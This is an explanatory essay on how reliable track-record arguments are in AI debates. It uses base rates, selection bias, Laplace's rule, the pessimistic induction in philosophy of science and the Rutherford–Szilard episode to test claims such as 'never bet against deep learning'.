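# How reliable are arguments from past track records in debates about AI?

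## What a track-record argument is and how to test one

A track-record argument infers how a present claim, method or person will fare from how similar ones fared in the past. Such arguments are common on all sides of debates about artificial intelligence, where people disagree about machines that do not exist yet and much of their evidence comes from the past. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that skeptics had repeatedly claimed there were things deep learning (training many-layered neural networks, the method behind today's AI) would never do, and had quickly been proved wrong. He concluded that "you should never bet against deep learning," which Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists among the essay's main points.

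The political scientist John Mueller argues in the other direction in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). He lists a century of prophecies of doom, from the claim after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilization to forecasts of nuclear war in the 1970s and 1980s. None came true, and he expects the same of the warning that AI may wipe out humanity. A third argument is that people have been predicting dates for machine intelligence for decades and getting them wrong, so the current dates are probably wrong too. This argument draws on collections such as Patrick Grady's online *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, whose earliest entry dates from 1958.

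All three have the same form:

> Past cases of kind K turned out R.
> This is a case of kind K.
> So it will probably turn out R.

For Aschenbrenner, K is "claims that deep learning cannot do something" and R is "soon refuted." The set of past cases is the reference class, and the share of them that turned out R is the base rate. One forecast can belong to several reference classes. For example, a prediction of dangerous superhuman AI by 2030 is a bet on deep learning, a dated AI forecast and a prophecy of doom. The form of the argument is fine. Insurers use it profitably to price policies, but they have complete records of which drivers crashed and which did not.

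### Why AI debates lean on history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) studied what prominent writers have said about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people across a range of tasks, will transform society. They concluded that the two sides disagree less about the technology than about the history and future of technological change.

They call one camp transformationalists and the other skeptics. Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, derives it from a "Law of Accelerating Returns" that he traces back to the Big Bang. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Weak skeptics, such as the forecaster Theodore Modis, also extrapolate long-run trends but expect them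 to flatten. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology that far ahead. Acemoglu limited his own estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

On Fisher and Severini's account the camps disagree about three things:

- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people could recognize it if it did
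- what stretch of time a forecaster may reason over
- whether technology will go on growing exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate

They model the last of these as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. They cite economists who estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which would suggest that the bottlenecks are winning, while Kurzweil's curves suggest that the innovations are.

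Data alone has not settled whether progress is exponential. Modis's early research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil thinks the record of progress shows exponential growth, while Modis thinks it may be the middle of an S-curve, which looks much the same until growth slows. S-curve forecasts have also failed. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to level off at around 72%, but it is now about 92% in the United States.

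Fisher and Severini hold that none of the three questions can be answered with scientific proof, and that the heavier burden lies on the transformationalists, who need favorable answers to all of them. The first claim seems too strong, because Modis's 72% was a forecast about a trajectory and it visibly failed. The second claim is fair to people who argue from a law of history, but someone who expects AGI because of what present systems can do needs a much shorter trend. Fisher and Severini also chose which writers to discuss, so their paper shows that historical arguments matter to influential people in both camps, but not how many others reason that way.

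### How much one example proves

An example can fit a claim perfectly and still be no evidence for it. In *How to sort evidence from B.S.*, Greenberg and Travis M. warn against asking whether an observation is consistent with a hypothesis. They recommend asking how many times more likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, which is called the likelihood ratio.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for using it. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, and

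new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

In the entry's real-world example, a randomly chosen American had a 0.87% chance of dying during 2000. Suppose we learn that the person was 75 or older. People of that age made up 57% of those who died but under 6% of those who lived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, but this ratio raises the chance of death to 8.2%. Although this is strong evidence, the person still probably lived, because the starting odds of death were so low.

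Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, often meets the argument that AI will turn out fine because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out fine. Someone who goes looking for a false alarm will find one whether nine alarms in ten are false or only one in ten. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search is certain to succeed if most alarms are false and succeeds 99% of the time if most are genuine. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so a person who was 50% confident that most alarms are false should move to 50.3%. Alexander estimates that an example someone searched for on purpose "updates you almost zero." He applies this to his own side too, which likes to cite a physicist who dismissed nuclear chain reactions a day before another worked out how to get one. He notes that a single example can refute "always" or "never," but few people in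 these debates claim that much certainty.

How the speaker chose the example therefore matters as much as the example. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has a neat illustration in Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* A coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favors heads? Yudkowsky's answer is that it could be almost anything, and the arithmetic bears him out:

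| How the speaker chose what to report | Chance that the coin favors heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three flips before seeing any result | 89% |
| Looked at all ten and names three heads whenever there are three to name | 59% |
| Names every flip that came up heads | 6% |

In the top row, each head doubles the odds, giving 8 to 1. In the bottom row, the other seven flips must have been tails because they weren't reported. The middle row is the usual position in a debate, where relying on three true reports is only slightly better than guessing.

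Dismissing every example an opponent offers would be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns against it because someone who already knows the dispute still has to account for any awkward fact the opponent raises. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, adds that a convincing case for a false claim is often hard to make, so making one is some evidence for the claim. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the search was. Anyone can find one failed forecast in an afternoon, but a complete list with no exceptions would be much harder to produce if the rule it supports were false.

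### Remembered cases are a skewed sample

Examples can mislead even when nobody cherry-picks them, because good stories are more likely to be remembered and published. Suppose experts dismiss 100 new ideas and are right about 90 of them and wrong about 10. Wrong dismissals make better stories, so suppose people have a 90% chance of remembering each one, but only a 5% chance of remembering each right one. On average, they will remember 9 wrong dismissals and 4.5 right ones, so 67% of the dismissals they remember were wrong, though the true rate is 10%.

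The true odds that a dismissal was wrong are 1 to 9, but people are 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as likely to remember a wrong dismissal as a right one, so the odds among remembered dismissals are 18 times 1/9, or 2 to 1. More examples do not remove this distortion. With 1,000 dismissals, people would recall 135, of which 90 were wrong. That is still 67%, but it now seems to rest on a large sample. Someone who knew the factor of 18 could divide the remembered odds by it to recover the true odds, but in real disputes hardly anyone does.

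This is selection bias, which means the examples are not a fair sample of the set they stand for. It can also affect surveys of experts. Bostrom took his dates for human-level AI from surveys, and Fisher and Severini point out that people who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer them. The more recent survey had a response rate of 31%. Selection bias is called survivorship bias when cases are missing because they failed or ended. Warnings of human extinction are the extreme example, because a list made by living people cannot include one that came true.

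Grady's archive shows how much an inclusion rule can do. According to the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions' *Methodology & scope*, an entry is either open, with its date still ahead, or closed, which means that events have falsified the forecast or its maker has retracted it. There is no category for a forecast that came true. A failure rate of 100% among the closed entries is thus a product of the rule, and says nothing about AI forecasters in general. (The title is candid about this. The trouble starts when somebody cites the list as a track record.)

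Other lists give different success rates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI, and by September 2026 one of the five settled ones had come true. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* covers forecasts on all topics made since 2008 on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Of the 5,807 graded by November 2026, 41% came true cleanly. The annual *State of AI Report* grades every forecast it publishes, and for 2018 to 2025 it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48% if partial hits count as misses. None of these lists is a random sample of AI forecasts, and they differ in selection, difficulty and time span. A debater can still find a list to support almost any success rate between zero and a half.

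### What an unbroken run is worth

Suppose the cases are a fair sample and every one went the same way. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how far to trust such a run. He began from ignorance, treating every possible success rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* successes in *n* trials, the chance of another is

∫pⁿ⁺¹dp ÷ ∫pⁿdp = (n+1)/(n+2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

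After ten successes in ten cases, the rule of succession gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next case will also succeed. That is high, but well short of "always." The probability that the next ten cases will all succeed is only 11/21, or about 52%.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Both assumptions often fail in arguments about AI. If one new generation of models refutes ten claims about what deep learning cannot do, the refutations share a cause and amount to something closer to a single trial. After a single success, the rule gives only 2/3, or 67%. Changed conditions are a worse problem, because the old rate may no longer apply and no formula based on counting can detect this. Laplace acknowledged the limits of counting when, after applying the rule to the sunrise, he remarked that the odds would be far higher for somebody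 who understood what makes the sun rise.

### Four tests

Four questions follow from all this, and they apply equally to optimists, skeptics and people who warn of disaster.

1. Did anyone count the full set? The count has to include the cases that went the other way. To argue from false alarms, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, one must show that they are commoner than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco or leaded gasoline. Alexander doubts that anybody has done this and suspects it may be impossible. For worries in general he may be right, but for dated forecasts the work is tedious rather than impossible. A fair method of choosing cases also helps where nobody can count everything. For Luu's *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so that his own opinion of them could not decide who got in.

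2. Does a fixed rule decide the outcome? In 2018 the authors of the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. They graded it a miss in 2019, and by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. A scorer with no deadline could call that forecast a hit. Probabilities raise a further difficulty. Mueller complains that people who give AI a 10% chance of destroying humanity within a decade can say afterwards that they were "90 percent right." He has a point about the single case. But survival would also be weak evidence against them, since it has a chance of 0.9 if they are correct and 1 if there is no risk at all, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favor of no risk.

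3. Are the cases independent? Mueller quotes the diplomat Joseph Grew, the historian Arnold Toynbee and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, all of whom expected another great war. One fact, that the war did not come, refuted all three, so they add less to his count than three unrelated alarms would.

4. Does the mechanism behind the pattern still operate? A record is a guide to the future only if whatever produced it is still at work, and for a person's record that means looking at the reasons behind the predictions. In Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the subject is a widely cited critic of the AI industry who in November 2024 called Meta "kind of a dying company." Its revenue grew 22% the next year. Luu also examined the argument and found that it rested on outside estimates of Facebook's traffic instead of the company's own revenue or user figures.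 As he observes, somebody else could have the same record of misses with perfectly reasonable arguments that happened not to pan out, and a forecaster could be right every time for bad reasons.

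## The argument that most accepted theories were later abandoned

Scientific realism is the view that our most successful scientific theories are probably at least roughly true, and that the unseen things they describe, such as atoms and genes, exist. Its best-known defense, the no-miracles argument, is that the accurate predictions of these theories would otherwise be a miracle.

The pessimistic induction is the argument that we should expect to give up most of our current scientific theories, because past scientists had theories that also worked well and later gave up most of them. It isn't about AI, but philosophers have examined it more closely than any other track-record argument, and most of the mistakes they found are easy to make in other arguments of this kind.

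The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces this argument to a quarrel over the "bankruptcy of science" in Paris in the 1890s. Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that scientists themselves ended up admitting that their celebrated discoveries were mistakes, and he saw no reason to think his own century was an exception. The physiologist Charles Richet answered with a list of successes. In 1978 the philosopher Hilary Putnam revived the argument as a "disastrous" induction that realists would have to block.

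### Laudan's twelve theories

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, supplied the list that philosophers have argued over ever since. He named twelve theories that had worked well in their day, although we now think that the things at the center of them never existed:

- In astronomy and mechanics, the crystalline spheres that carried the planets, and circular inertia.
- In chemistry and heat, phlogiston (a substance that burning things were supposed to give off), caloric (a fluid that was supposed to be heat) and the vibratory theory of heat.
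- In electricity and light, the effluvial theory of static electricity, the electromagnetic ether and the optical ether.
- In medicine and biology, the four humors, vital forces and spontaneous generation.
- In geology, catastrophism with its worldwide flood.

Laudan added that for every highly successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find "half a dozen once successful theories" that do not. If he was right, six out of seven successful theories were false.

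But the sentence begins "I daresay," and he had not counted the theories. He admitted elsewhere in the paper that a proper test would take an extensive search of the historical record, which he could not do there. His wording also sets a stricter test for the survivors, which have to be "highly successful," than for the failures, which only have to be "once successful." That difference would lower the count of survivors relative to failures.

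The count also depends on what it means to abandon a theory. Augustin Fresnel believed that light was a vibration in the ether, and he worked out equations for how much light a surface reflects. Physicists dropped the ether, but the equations reappeared in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henri Poincaré concluded that relations like these are what science really discovers. Under Laudan's rule, Fresnel's theory fails because the ether doesn't exist, but somebody who only wanted to predict reflections would count it as a success.

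### A random sample from reference works

The philosopher Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, tried to replace the famous cases with a random sample. He searched an Oxford dictionary of chemistry, another of physics, and *The Oxford Companion to the History of Modern Science* for the words "theory," "entity" and "posit" (a posit is something a theory says exists). This gave him 1,046 entries, and he picked 40 of them with a random number generator.

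| Status today | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 32 | atom, enzyme, isotope, covalent bonds |
| Abandoned | 3 | ether, absolute space, epigenesis |
| Debated | 5 | multiverse, superstrings, jumping genes |

With only 40 draws, the share of abandoned posits among all 1,046 entries could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, but not six in seven. If the sample is badly wrong, it must be because the books it was drawn from are unrepresentative.

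The sample may well favor surviving posits. A chemistry dictionary explains the words chemists use, so it will have an entry for polar lipids but none for most of the abandoned ideas of the 1700s. Mizrahi points out that the dictionaries do cover caloric and phlogiston and that the *Companion* goes back to the Renaissance. Laudan's ratio is 6 abandoned posits to 1 surviving, while the sample has 3 abandoned and 32 surviving. To reconcile the two, a surviving posit would have to be 64 times as likely as an abandoned one to get an entry. That figure is absurd for famous posits, but it may be too low for ideas that a few dozen people held for 20 years and then forgot. A textbook printed in 1850 would be a fairer source, because its editors could not have known what would last.

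Counting posits is also different from counting theories. At least half of the 32 accepted items, such as ion pairs, counterions and molecular orbitals, presuppose that matter consists of atoms. They would mostly be kept or abandoned together, so they are closer to one success for atomic theory than to sixteen separate ones. Scientists can also keep a posit after abandoning the theory that introduced it. They still accept the electron but have rejected much of what Niels Bohr's early theory claimed about it, so this case is a success in a count of posits but a failure in a count of theories.

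Some of the labels are odd too. Mizrahi lists epigenesis, the view that an embryo's parts form gradually, as abandoned, though it beat the rival view that they are present in miniature from the start. He lists jumping genes as debated, though biologists accept them. Both errors count against his own conclusion, so they don't suggest bias, but a single wrong label matters when only three items are listed as abandoned.

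Mizrahi's follow-up test is much weaker. He took 50 random results from a search for "posit" in life-science articles published since 1982, found 32 current posits in them, and observed that this is more than Laudan's twelve abandoned ones. But the number he found depends on how many results he drew, and recent articles naturally mention things that recent scientists believe in. The dictionary sample is more useful. It makes a ratio of six to one look unlikely for ideas important enough to have an entry, though it omits forgotten ones.

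### When the failures happened

Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, objects to the dates of Laudan's cases. He measures scientific work by the number of journal articles, which has doubled every 15 to 22 years for the past three centuries. If output doubles every *d* years, then the share of all work up to year *S* that scientists had already done by year *T* is

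1/2ⁿ, where n = (S − T)/d.

For 1915 and 2010, with a doubling time of 20 years, *n* is 4.75 and the share is just under 4%. With a doubling time of 22 years, it is 5%. Scientists had abandoned all twelve of Laudan's theories by 1915, so all of them come from the first 5% of scientific work. More than 80% of the work came after 1950, and Fahrbach argues that the best theories have hardly changed in that period. His examples include evolution, the germ theory of infectious disease and the conservation of mass-energy. He thinks pessimists would struggle to find even one or two equally successful theories that scientists abandoned.

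The arithmetic is fine, but it assumes that a year with more articles should count for more. Fahrbach argues that it should because more work means more varied and more precise tests, so a theory that survives a busy decade has survived more testing than one that lasted through a quiet century. He admits that the link is imperfect. In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, he notes that much of psychology's new data is spread over many small theories, none of which gains much from it, and that scientists seldom set out to retest a theory they already accept.

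A bigger problem is that if scientific work grows exponentially with a doubling time of 20 years, the latest 50 years always contain 82% of all the work done so far, whatever the date. A physicist in 1900 could have said that four fifths of science had happened since 1850 and that the ether theory had survived all of it. Fahrbach calls this the objection from the past. He replies that the absolute amount of evidence is what matters, and that today's best theories have passed far more and far better tests than any theory that was later refuted.

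This is convincing for the germ theory of disease. It is harder to check as a general rule, because Fahrbach only loosely defines how successful a theory has to be, which makes it easy to leave out theories that were later abandoned. He also sets aside fundamental physics, where the predictions are most precise, partly because two of its most successful theories seem to contradict each other. He gives his reasons openly, but he still excludes the cases most likely to count against his argument.

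### The missing base rate

Suppose somebody finished the count and found that six in seven successful theories of the past really were false. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, argue that this still would not tell us whether to believe a successful theory today. They start with a medical test:

1. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test always detects it.
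2. The test also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people, which is about 50 of the other 999.
3. So about 51 people in 1,000 test positive, and one of them is ill.
4. A person who tests positive therefore has a 1 in 51 chance of having the disease, or about 2%.

The answer is lower than 95% because, as with the deaths in 2000, the starting odds are too low for a likelihood ratio of 20 to overcome. Studies have found that physicians, too, mistakenly answer 95%.

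A theory's success corresponds to a positive test result, and its truth to the illness. The realist says that false theories rarely succeed, so a successful theory is probably true. That follows only if true theories are not too rare among the candidates that scientists consider. We can't tell how rare they are from the theories in today's textbooks, because scientists chose those theories for their success.

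The pessimist's argument has the same gap. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, success is an equally good test of truth in both periods.

| | Past | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate theories that are true | 1 in 121 | 1 in 5 |
| True theories that succeed | 100% | 100% |
| False theories that succeed | 5% | 5% |
| Successful theories that are true | 1 in 7 | 5 in 6 |

Laudan's ratio holds in the left column and realism in the right. To rule out this combination, the pessimist would have to show that true theories are as rare among the candidates now as they used to be. Nobody has a list of the candidates, and it isn't clear what should be on it. *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (Saatsi 2005) asks whether we should count only the proposals of eminent scientists or everything that got into a journal.

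Magnus and Callender think this explains why the debate never ends. Realists and pessimists can each choose a base rate that gives the answer they want, and more historical examples will not force either side to change it. They allow that hundreds of clear cases of successful but false theories ought to make a realist uncomfortable, but philosophers are still arguing about the same few cases.

### Turnover

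A complete count can also mislead through what the philosopher Marc Lange called the turnover fallacy in 2002. Saatsi explains it with a company board. Suppose a board of ten has changed membership 240 times in the past ten years, but nine members have been there the whole time and one seat has changed hands 240 times. Of the 250 people who have sat on the board, 240, or 96%, have left. Nine of the ten current members are nevertheless secure, so it would be a mistake to infer from the turnover that most of the board will soon be gone.

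In the same way, a few scientific fields can account for most of the abandoned theories. Fahrbach imagines 100 fields that each have one accepted theory and together have abandoned 300, three quarters of all the theories they ever accepted. If every field has changed its theory three times, all the current theories look doubtful. But the total is the same if ten fields have changed theirs 30 times each and the other 90 have never changed. To avoid this problem, Lange asks for the premise that at most times in the past, most of the theories accepted *at that time* were false. Listing more abandoned theories cannot establish this premise.

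As the new member, though, you still have reason to worry. You got your seat because somebody left it, and in the extreme case, where only one seat keeps changing hands, that seat is yours. A theory that has just replaced another is in a similar position, unlike a long-standing one.

Some parts of science do seem to be stable. Carnegie Mellon University's *Networks of Concepts Demonstrate How Scientific Knowledge Grows* describes research that mapped how scientific concepts connect. The researchers found that a field's core concepts change less as the field develops, while more and more ideas gather at the edges. This is evidence about which concepts scientists keep using, but a concept can stay in use without being right.

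Saatsi accepts the point about turnover but denies that it affects Laudan's argument. On his reading, Laudan was attacking the inference from success to truth, not predicting that today's theories would be replaced. If success were a reliable sign of truth, most of today's successful theories would be true, and the past theories that contradict them would be false. But many of those past theories were also successful, so success is not a reliable sign of truth. Turnover makes no difference to this argument, because a false theory is false whether or not anyone replaces it. The no-miracles argument appeals only to success, so a realist who wants to rely on the survival of some theories needs a separate argument that survival is a sign of truth. Saatsi knew of none in 2005, though Fahrbach's work on accumulated evidence looks like an attempt at one.

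This is a good defense of Laudan, but it doesn't remove the need to count cases. Mizrahi points out in *Historical Inductions* that a reliable sign need not be infallible. High test scores can be a reliable sign that a student will do well at college even though some high scorers fail. Similarly, a dozen exceptions damage the link between success and truth only if they are a large share of the successful theories, and nobody knows whether they are. Saatsi's defense is also of little use to people arguing about AI, because they are usually making forecasts, which turnover affects directly.

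### From theories to the people who make them

In 2006, the philosopher Kyle Stanford proposed a different induction, about scientists rather than theories. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of. But Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the day supported just as well. If so, today's scientists are probably missing some too. Mizrahi lists the eight historical sequences Stanford relies on. In one, physicists went from particle theories of light in the eighteenth century to wave theories in the nineteenth and then to quantum mechanics. In another, ideas about heredity went from Darwin's pangenesis to August Weismann's germ plasm to Mendelian and then molecular genetics.

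Mizrahi replies that eight chosen cases are no better a sample than Laudan's twelve, and that the same episodes fit an optimistic reading just as well, since in every one somebody eventually thought of the better theory. The selection is also limited because historians can record a missed alternative only after somebody finds it. The list omits cases where there was no good alternative to miss and cases where everybody is still missing one, so it cannot support either a high or a low estimate of how often scientists miss good alternatives.

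Even so, Stanford's induction is less vulnerable than Laudan's to the objection that science has improved. Fahrbach can argue that old failures are a poor guide to new theories because instruments and evidence have improved enormously since 1800. It is much less obvious that people have become better at thinking of alternative theories, so the cause of the old failures may still be present.

The objection about changed methods also applies here. Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, argues that pessimists must show that our predecessors' unreliability is relevant to our own, which it may not be if we work differently. The objection is fair, but new methods alone are not enough, because every generation has had them and could have made the same excuse. A new method undermines the inference only if it removes the cause of the old mistakes. For example, better thermometers would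 not have helped anyone who had never thought of an alternative to caloric, the fluid that heat was once believed to be.

### Smaller questions

Magnus and Callender distinguish wholesale arguments from retail ones, a distinction that is useful well beyond philosophy of science. A wholesale argument tries to settle all or most cases at once, like "successful theories are generally true" or "successful theories are generally abandoned." A retail argument is about one particular thing, such as whether neutrinos exist. Magnus and Callender think wholesale arguments about realism are hopeless because those arguments depend on a base rate that nobody can find. Retail arguments often need no such base rate, or need one that scientists can measure. For example, physicists looking for the W particle had to know how often other collisions would produce similar signals, and they could work this out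 from separately tested theories.

The quarrel in Paris ended with a retail argument, one that relied on evidence for a particular theory rather than on how often similar theories turn out to be true. Many scientists of the 1890s thought atoms were at most a convenient fiction. Then Albert Einstein explained that tiny particles in a liquid jitter because atoms hit them, and Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the leading skeptics then accepted atoms one after another, and the pessimism about science faded.

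A local induction draws on the record of a single field or type of study, which is more than one case but less than all of science. Fahrbach, who opposes the global version, finds the philosopher Samuel Ruhmkorff's local induction about certain medical studies especially convincing. Fahrbach cites such a record, a 2005 review by John Ioannidis of 49 clinical studies, each with more than 1,000 citations. Later studies of at least similar size and quality contradicted 16% of the claims that a treatment worked, and found a weaker effect for another 16%. One of the contradicted claims was that hormone pills protect women from heart disease after menopause.

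Nearly a third of these results did not hold up, which is a sound reason to be wary of the next famous trial. The studies share a method, somebody could list them all, and the later trials separately checked their results. Theories in general lack such a separate check. In Magnus and Callender's example, doctors can find out how good the test was because infected patients eventually develop symptoms. No comparable sign later shows that a theory is true.

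Many claims about AI are easier to check than scientific theories. A dated forecast can be checked when the date arrives, and if somebody says that a system will never do a certain task, others can try the task on the next system. Researchers can therefore often get the base rates that philosophers cannot get for theories, provided they choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. For example, to test the saying that AI's critics are always wrong, they could check every claim about the limits of neural networks in a single year's conference papers, including the claims nobody has quoted since.

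Each leading chatbot soon loses its place to a newer one, and this record is a good guide to how long the next model will lead. It is very weak evidence about how long the present approach to AI will last, because developers have been using the same basic method since the 1980s. They train neural networks by gradient descent, which means making many small corrections that each reduce the error.

A question about one system usually allows a retail argument, which relies on evidence about that particular case. If the question is whether AI will soon be able to run a company's accounts, one can look at which parts of the job current systems get wrong and whether the last few versions got them wrong less often. Wholesale claims such as "Deep learning always wins" and "AI always disappoints" can supply a starting probability if somebody has counted the past cases fairly, but a few months of results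 on the accounts should outweigh it.

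## The argument that experts call things impossible just before they happen

Some people argue that because experts have often called something impossible shortly before somebody did it, experts who call something impossible today are probably wrong too. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke stated a version of this as a law in 1962. As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes it, a "distinguished but elderly scientist" who says that something is possible is almost certainly right, and one who says it is impossible is "very probably wrong." The review half-jokingly applies the law to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of the leading AI textbook, who says that superintelligent AI is possible.

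Russell's favorite example comes from nuclear physics. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he recalls that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms, and that the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. He concludes that an authority can call something impossible only hours before someone has the idea that makes it possible. He adds that this doesn't prove AI will be a catastrophe, and that a convincing case for a more than negligible risk is enough.

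### What Rutherford said

Reports differ on what Rutherford said in Leicester on September 11, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. According to the Times, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he said that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine." In Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), such hopes are "the merest moonshine." *Nuclear Fission*, by Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), quotes a version that covers only "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge." *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, said that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. It also said that the atom now had at least eighty constituents, apparently a garbled reference to the eighty-odd chemical elements.

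His reason was sound. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit for the energy of single particles), much more than the proton had brought with it. But according to a figure Rutherford gave in 1936, only about one proton in 100 million scored a useful hit. If each proton carried a million electron volts, then

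energy in ÷ energy out = (100,000,000 × 1,000,000) ÷ 17,000,000 ≈ 6 million.

Nobody has ever made a power source out of this method.

Other scientists were divided. Badash and colleagues describe an Associated Press story in which three American scientists accepted Rutherford's technical point. A fourth, H. H. Sheldon, did not believe that the discovery of new principles had ended, and the accelerator builder Ernest Lawrence called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship." The reporter could not have known who would be right, so this small sample is fairer than the one remark that became famous.

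Distinguished scientists had also been predicting atomic power for three decades. The chemist Frederick Soddy was writing about the enormous energy in atoms by 1903. In 1922 Francis Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture. Someone could use this history to argue that experts see great inventions coming. But the optimists were often wrong about how atomic power would be achieved. Lawrence hoped to hit atomic nuclei more accurately, and Arno Brasch of the University of Berlin was collecting lightning on a Swiss mountain.

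### What Szilard had and what he lacked

Szilard's idea was to find an element that neutrons could split and that "would emit two neutrons when it absorbed one neutron," as UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* quotes him. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. Each split would cause two more, and after 80 doublings about 10²⁴ atoms would be splitting, as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. This gets around Rutherford's objection because the reaction supplies its own projectiles.

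Szilard may not have had the idea the next day. The historian Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, notes that he told the story in two ways. In one, he had the idea on September 12, as soon as he read the *Times*. In the other, which she finds more plausible, he fretted for weeks and had it in early October.

More importantly, Szilard did not know which element would work. The historian Alex Wellerstein reviewed Szilard's 1934 patent on Nuclear Secrecy Blog and called it "kind of a confused mess." One proposed chain reaction passes a pair of bound neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium. Another needs a beryllium reaction that uses more energy than it releases. Szilard had named uranium and thorium in an earlier claim, but he removed that claim from the final version. Wellerstein concludes that the patent describes neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and that a reader in 1934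 could reasonably have dismissed it.

The missing piece was fission. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 million electron volts. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been firing neutrons at uranium since 1934, but most people had taken the products for new, heavier elements.

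According to Bernstein's *Leo Szilard* (1987), the discovery of fission came five years after Szilard's idea, the first self-sustaining reaction nine years after it, and the bomb twelve years after it. Russell's "hours" are therefore the time between a dismissal and an idea that still had a major gap. Twelve years is still alarmingly fast, but it is the better figure for estimating how long a technology will take to arrive.

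### Whether Rutherford meant it

The historian John Jenkin, quoted by Backreaction, argues that Rutherford played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this. Rutherford said in 1916 that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people could live in peace, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes this concern. Around 1930, according to Badash and colleagues, he told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defense.

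But he was just as dismissive in private. He told an old friend not to be alarmed, because if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet." (It had happened in Gabon, where French scientists discovered in 1972 that uranium deposits had sustained a fission chain reaction about two billion years ago.) And in a public lecture in January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities," if only someone could produce them with little energy. It would be odd to say that in public if he was trying to keep people away from the subject.

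Badash and colleagues suggest that Rutherford had a simpler motive, irritation at wild newspaper stories. He probably meant what he said about accelerators and had not made up his mind about the rest. If Jenkin is right, the remark wasn't a forecast. Rutherford did not sincerely declare atomic power impossible on either reading, so his remark is a poor example of the pattern, even though it is the most famous one.

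Niels Bohr would be a better example. In January 1936, less than three years before the discovery of fission, he told the Danish academy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become."

### Flying machines

The astronomer Simon Newcomb is an even better example. In the Independent of October 22, 1903, he wondered whether flight was one of those problems "with which man can never cope." The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later. Like Rutherford, Newcomb had qualified his claim. He allowed that the new century might discover forces that would carry people between continents, and doubted only that steel, cloth and wire would do it with the power then available. Unlike Rutherford, he was wrong even with the qualifier, because the Wrights used spruce, muslin, wire and a gasoline engine.

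He also argued from geometry that large flying machines would be too heavy to fly. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but the area of its wings by only four. The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can carry itself by flying about 1.4 times as fast.

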